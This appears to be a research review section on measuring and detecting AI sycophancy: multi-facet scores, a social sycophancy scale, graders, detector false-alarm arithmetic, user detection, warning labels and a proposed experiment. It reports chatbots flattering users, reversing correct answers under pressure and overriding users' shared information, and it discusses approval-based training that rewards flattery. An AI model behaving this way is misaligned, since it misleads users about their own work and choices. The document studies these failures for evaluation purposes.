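Like hosts that check several features of an egg, testers have reason to score agreement, praise, warmth and relationship-seeking separately, since an assistant can improve on one and get worse on another. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, it was sycophantic in 7.4% of scenarios, down from 64.4%, but it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices, in 41.8%, up from 5.5%. A sycophancy score alone would have missed that increase. An instruction that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy to 24.9% with almost none of the other failures, though the researchers had tuned it to their own test.

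*ELEPHANT* partly mixes these cues. When the researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna write warm replies that still reached the right conclusion, *ELEPHANT*'s scorer flagged 94% of them for validation. Some of the rise in *ELEPHANT* scores that Yang and colleagues measured during early training may therefore reflect appropriate kindness.

A combined score also gives a company little idea of what to fix. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work without the model changing its position, so a test that counts changed answers would miss it.

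Psychologists have built a questionnaire that separates some of these cues. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed it over four studies:

1. They wrote 30 statements from dictionary definitions and earlier research. In the first study, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how well the statements described the chatbot.
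2. They kept 16 statements and tested them on 291 more people, using conversations with chatbots instructed either to flatter the user or to challenge them. Eight statements survived, and the ratings fell into three groups.
3. A new sample of 295 people rated other conversations, and the same three groups fitted their answers acceptably.
4. Three language models used the scale to rate all 838 conversations in the collection.

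The researchers called the three groups (facets) uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. The table shows how each facet correlated with readers' impressions of the chatbot in the second and third studies. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

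| | Trust | Intention to use | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Whole scale | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.01, −0.01 | −0.11, −0.11 |

Excitement correlated with favourable impressions and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, so the two nearly cancelled out in the total score. If raters respond the same way, training on their approval would make an assistant more enthusiastic and less openly flattering, and the total score might barely change. The result fits the cheerful tone that Meta got by training on hearts. But the correlations don't show that enthusiasm caused the good impressions. The participants were also reading other people's conversations, and praise might have bothered them less if it had been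 for their own work.

The language models were worse at separating the facets than the researchers' conclusion implies. On a five-point scale, people rated the flattering chatbots only about 0.4 points higher for excitement than the challenging ones. The gap in the models' ratings was about two points, similar to their gaps for the other facets. The models' ratings of each chatbot may all reflect a single overall impression. A company that relied on such raters could end up with several scores that all measure the same thing. It would also need another measure for relationship-seeking, because none of the eight statements covers whether the chatbot claims feelings or a bond with the user.

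### Was the user right?

The scale's agreement questions measure whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, but not whether the viewpoint deserved support. Tests that count changed answers can have the same flaw. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of SycEval and checked 20 replies that its method had flagged as sycophantic but their own judge had cleared. In nine, the assistant had corrected its own error after the user challenged it. In the other eleven, it had kept its correct answer, and SycEval's grader had misread the wording.

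Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited preference data with a grader that deals with this by judging the claim and the reply separately. It first uses reference information to label each claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. It then rates how far the reply agrees, and flags inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for correction or qualification and the reply didn't provide it.

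To test assistants with this grader, the researchers wrote 3,298 probes, each a single message from one of 953 invented people. The probes cover five subjects, including facts, moral questions and the user's own work, and seven kinds of pressure, such as flattery and hostility. They also vary how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. These four factors make 210 combinations. The pressure labels are unreliable, because when two AI judges read a sample of the probes, they agreed that the intended pressure was the main one in only 23% of them. The probes can still measure how often an assistant agrees when it shouldn't, but they are poor evidence about which kind of pressure works best.

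The grader agreed with human labels on 92% of 299 examples and on 92.9% of another 99 labelled by five experts. Three of the researchers labelled the 299 and discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so outsiders might agree with the grader less often. The overall agreement rate also doesn't show which mistakes the grader makes. If only 8% of the examples had contained inappropriate agreement, a grader that never flagged anything would also have scored 92%.

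### How many flags are false alarms?

False alarms matter more when the problem is rare, as they do for hosts when cuckoos are rare. Suppose that 1% of conversations are exploitative, and that a detector catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) but also flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations:

- 100 are exploitative, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and it flags 495 of them.

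Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. In general, if *p* is the share of exploitative conversations, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 10% of conversations were exploitative, 67% of the same detector's flags would be correct. At 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. Readers therefore can't tell how reliable a detector's flags are if a company reports only that it catches 90% of cases. The company should also report the false-alarm rate and estimate how common exploitative conversations are. It can make that estimate by having people read a random sample of conversations, including ones the detector didn't flag.

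A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful, because it cuts the number of conversations to read from 10,000 to 585, including 90 of the 100 exploitative ones. A second detector could shorten the list, much as two separate warnings made reed warblers more likely to reject an egg. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag 81 exploitative conversations and about 25 others, so 77% of their joint flags would be right. But requiring both flags would miss 19 exploitative conversations instead of 10, and detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

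Existing detectors of sycophancy are often much worse than the one in the example. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again with a user who preferred the opposite answer. The models reversed themselves in 5% to 56% of replies. The best of the standard detectors trained to spot these reversals averaged 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Two language models without special training scored 55% and 52%. If a detector were 65% accurate on both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and 5% of replies were sycophantic, only about 9% of its flags would be right.

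The task was harder than it would be for a company, because the detectors were given only the reply and the researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference. Training the detectors on several model families also improved results, but they generally did worse on families left out of their training, so a company would have to retest its detector on each new model.

### Can users be the detectors?

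Users see every reply they get and often know things about their situation that no outside grader does. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, 2026) studied how users notice sycophancy, using about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had learned to distrust stock praise at the start of a reply. Others put the same question to another chatbot, or asked it again in a different tone to see whether the answer changed. In a test much like putting a model egg in a warbler's nest, one user proposed deliberately flawed business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all.

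Many users who noticed sycophancy wrote standing instructions that asked for criticism, or phrased their questions so as not to reveal the answer they hoped for. Some skipped over the chatbot's compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with chatbots. Others welcomed the validation, especially people who were isolated or recovering from trauma. By a rough keyword count, about as much of the discussion was positive as negative.

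These users had noticed enough to write about it, so the study can't show how many people never notice sycophancy. The signs they mention suggest that praise is easier to spot than agreement. In the questionnaire studies, readers trusted obsequious chatbots less, but uncritical agreement didn't affect their trust. Cheng and colleagues' participants also often called a reply objective when it echoed their own view.

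Even users who know about the problem may still be influenced. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and this banner had no detectable effect. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might "validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's also warned of harm to relationships and wellbeing.

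The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, rate it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. But they didn't measurably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results can't exclude a small but useful reduction in how right people felt, of about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the strongest warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship was almost certainly smaller than that.

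The warnings also didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and the researchers suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings instead of through trust. Noticing for oneself that a particular reply is flattery might protect people better than a general warning. But noticing doesn't always lead to rejecting, as with the scrub robins that pecked at a foreign egg and then kept it. User complaints can help a company find cases to investigate, but an absence of complaints is weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

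### A test of the whole hypothesis

Most existing experiments examine one step in the argument: what people approve of, what training does, or how people fare afterwards. A stronger test would follow a single cue through all three steps. Praise for a user's writing is a good candidate because other readers can judge whether the writing deserved it.

The researchers would prepare five versions of one assistant that differ only in how strongly they praise, from not at all to effusively. All five would give the same facts and criticisms. In the four-week trial of warmth, the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the researchers would need to score agreement, warmth and relationship-seeking separately to confirm that they had not changed.

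People working on a piece of writing would then use one randomly assigned version for four weeks. They would rate each answer as they received it, to measure immediate approval. At the end, they would guess how highly strangers would rate their work, and readers who didn't know which version anyone had used would rate it. The difference between the guess and the rating would show whether praise had distorted people's judgment of their own writing. The researchers would also record whether the writing had improved and whether people were still writing a month later, since encouragement may help them continue. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 people per version, or 8,000 in all.

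In the second half of the test, the researchers would train the same assistant on human choices between pairs of its answers. They would train a control copy the same way, but first edit each pair so that both answers contained equal praise. If praise spreads only because it accompanies better answers, or because of some other effect of training, it should increase in the control copy too. People would write the fine-tuning examples, since examples from commercial models could carry over the effects of earlier preference training. Every checkpoint would answer the same private prompts, in several wordings, before and after training. The researchers would use the praise scores to identify which of the five versions the trained assistant had come to resemble, and the four-week results to see how people fared with that version.

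The researchers should decide in advance how small a difference would count as none, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. Any of three results would then count against the hypothesis for praise:

- **People approve no more of any praising version than of the one without praise.** Approval then gives training no reason to favour praise.
- **People approve of praise, but it increases no more in the trained assistant than in the control copy.** Something other than selection on approval then explains any increase.
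- **Praise increases because people approve of it, but they end up no worse off.** At the level of praise the trained assistant reaches, they judge their work as accurately, write as well and persist as long as people who received none. Training has then made the assistant more complimentary without exploiting anyone.
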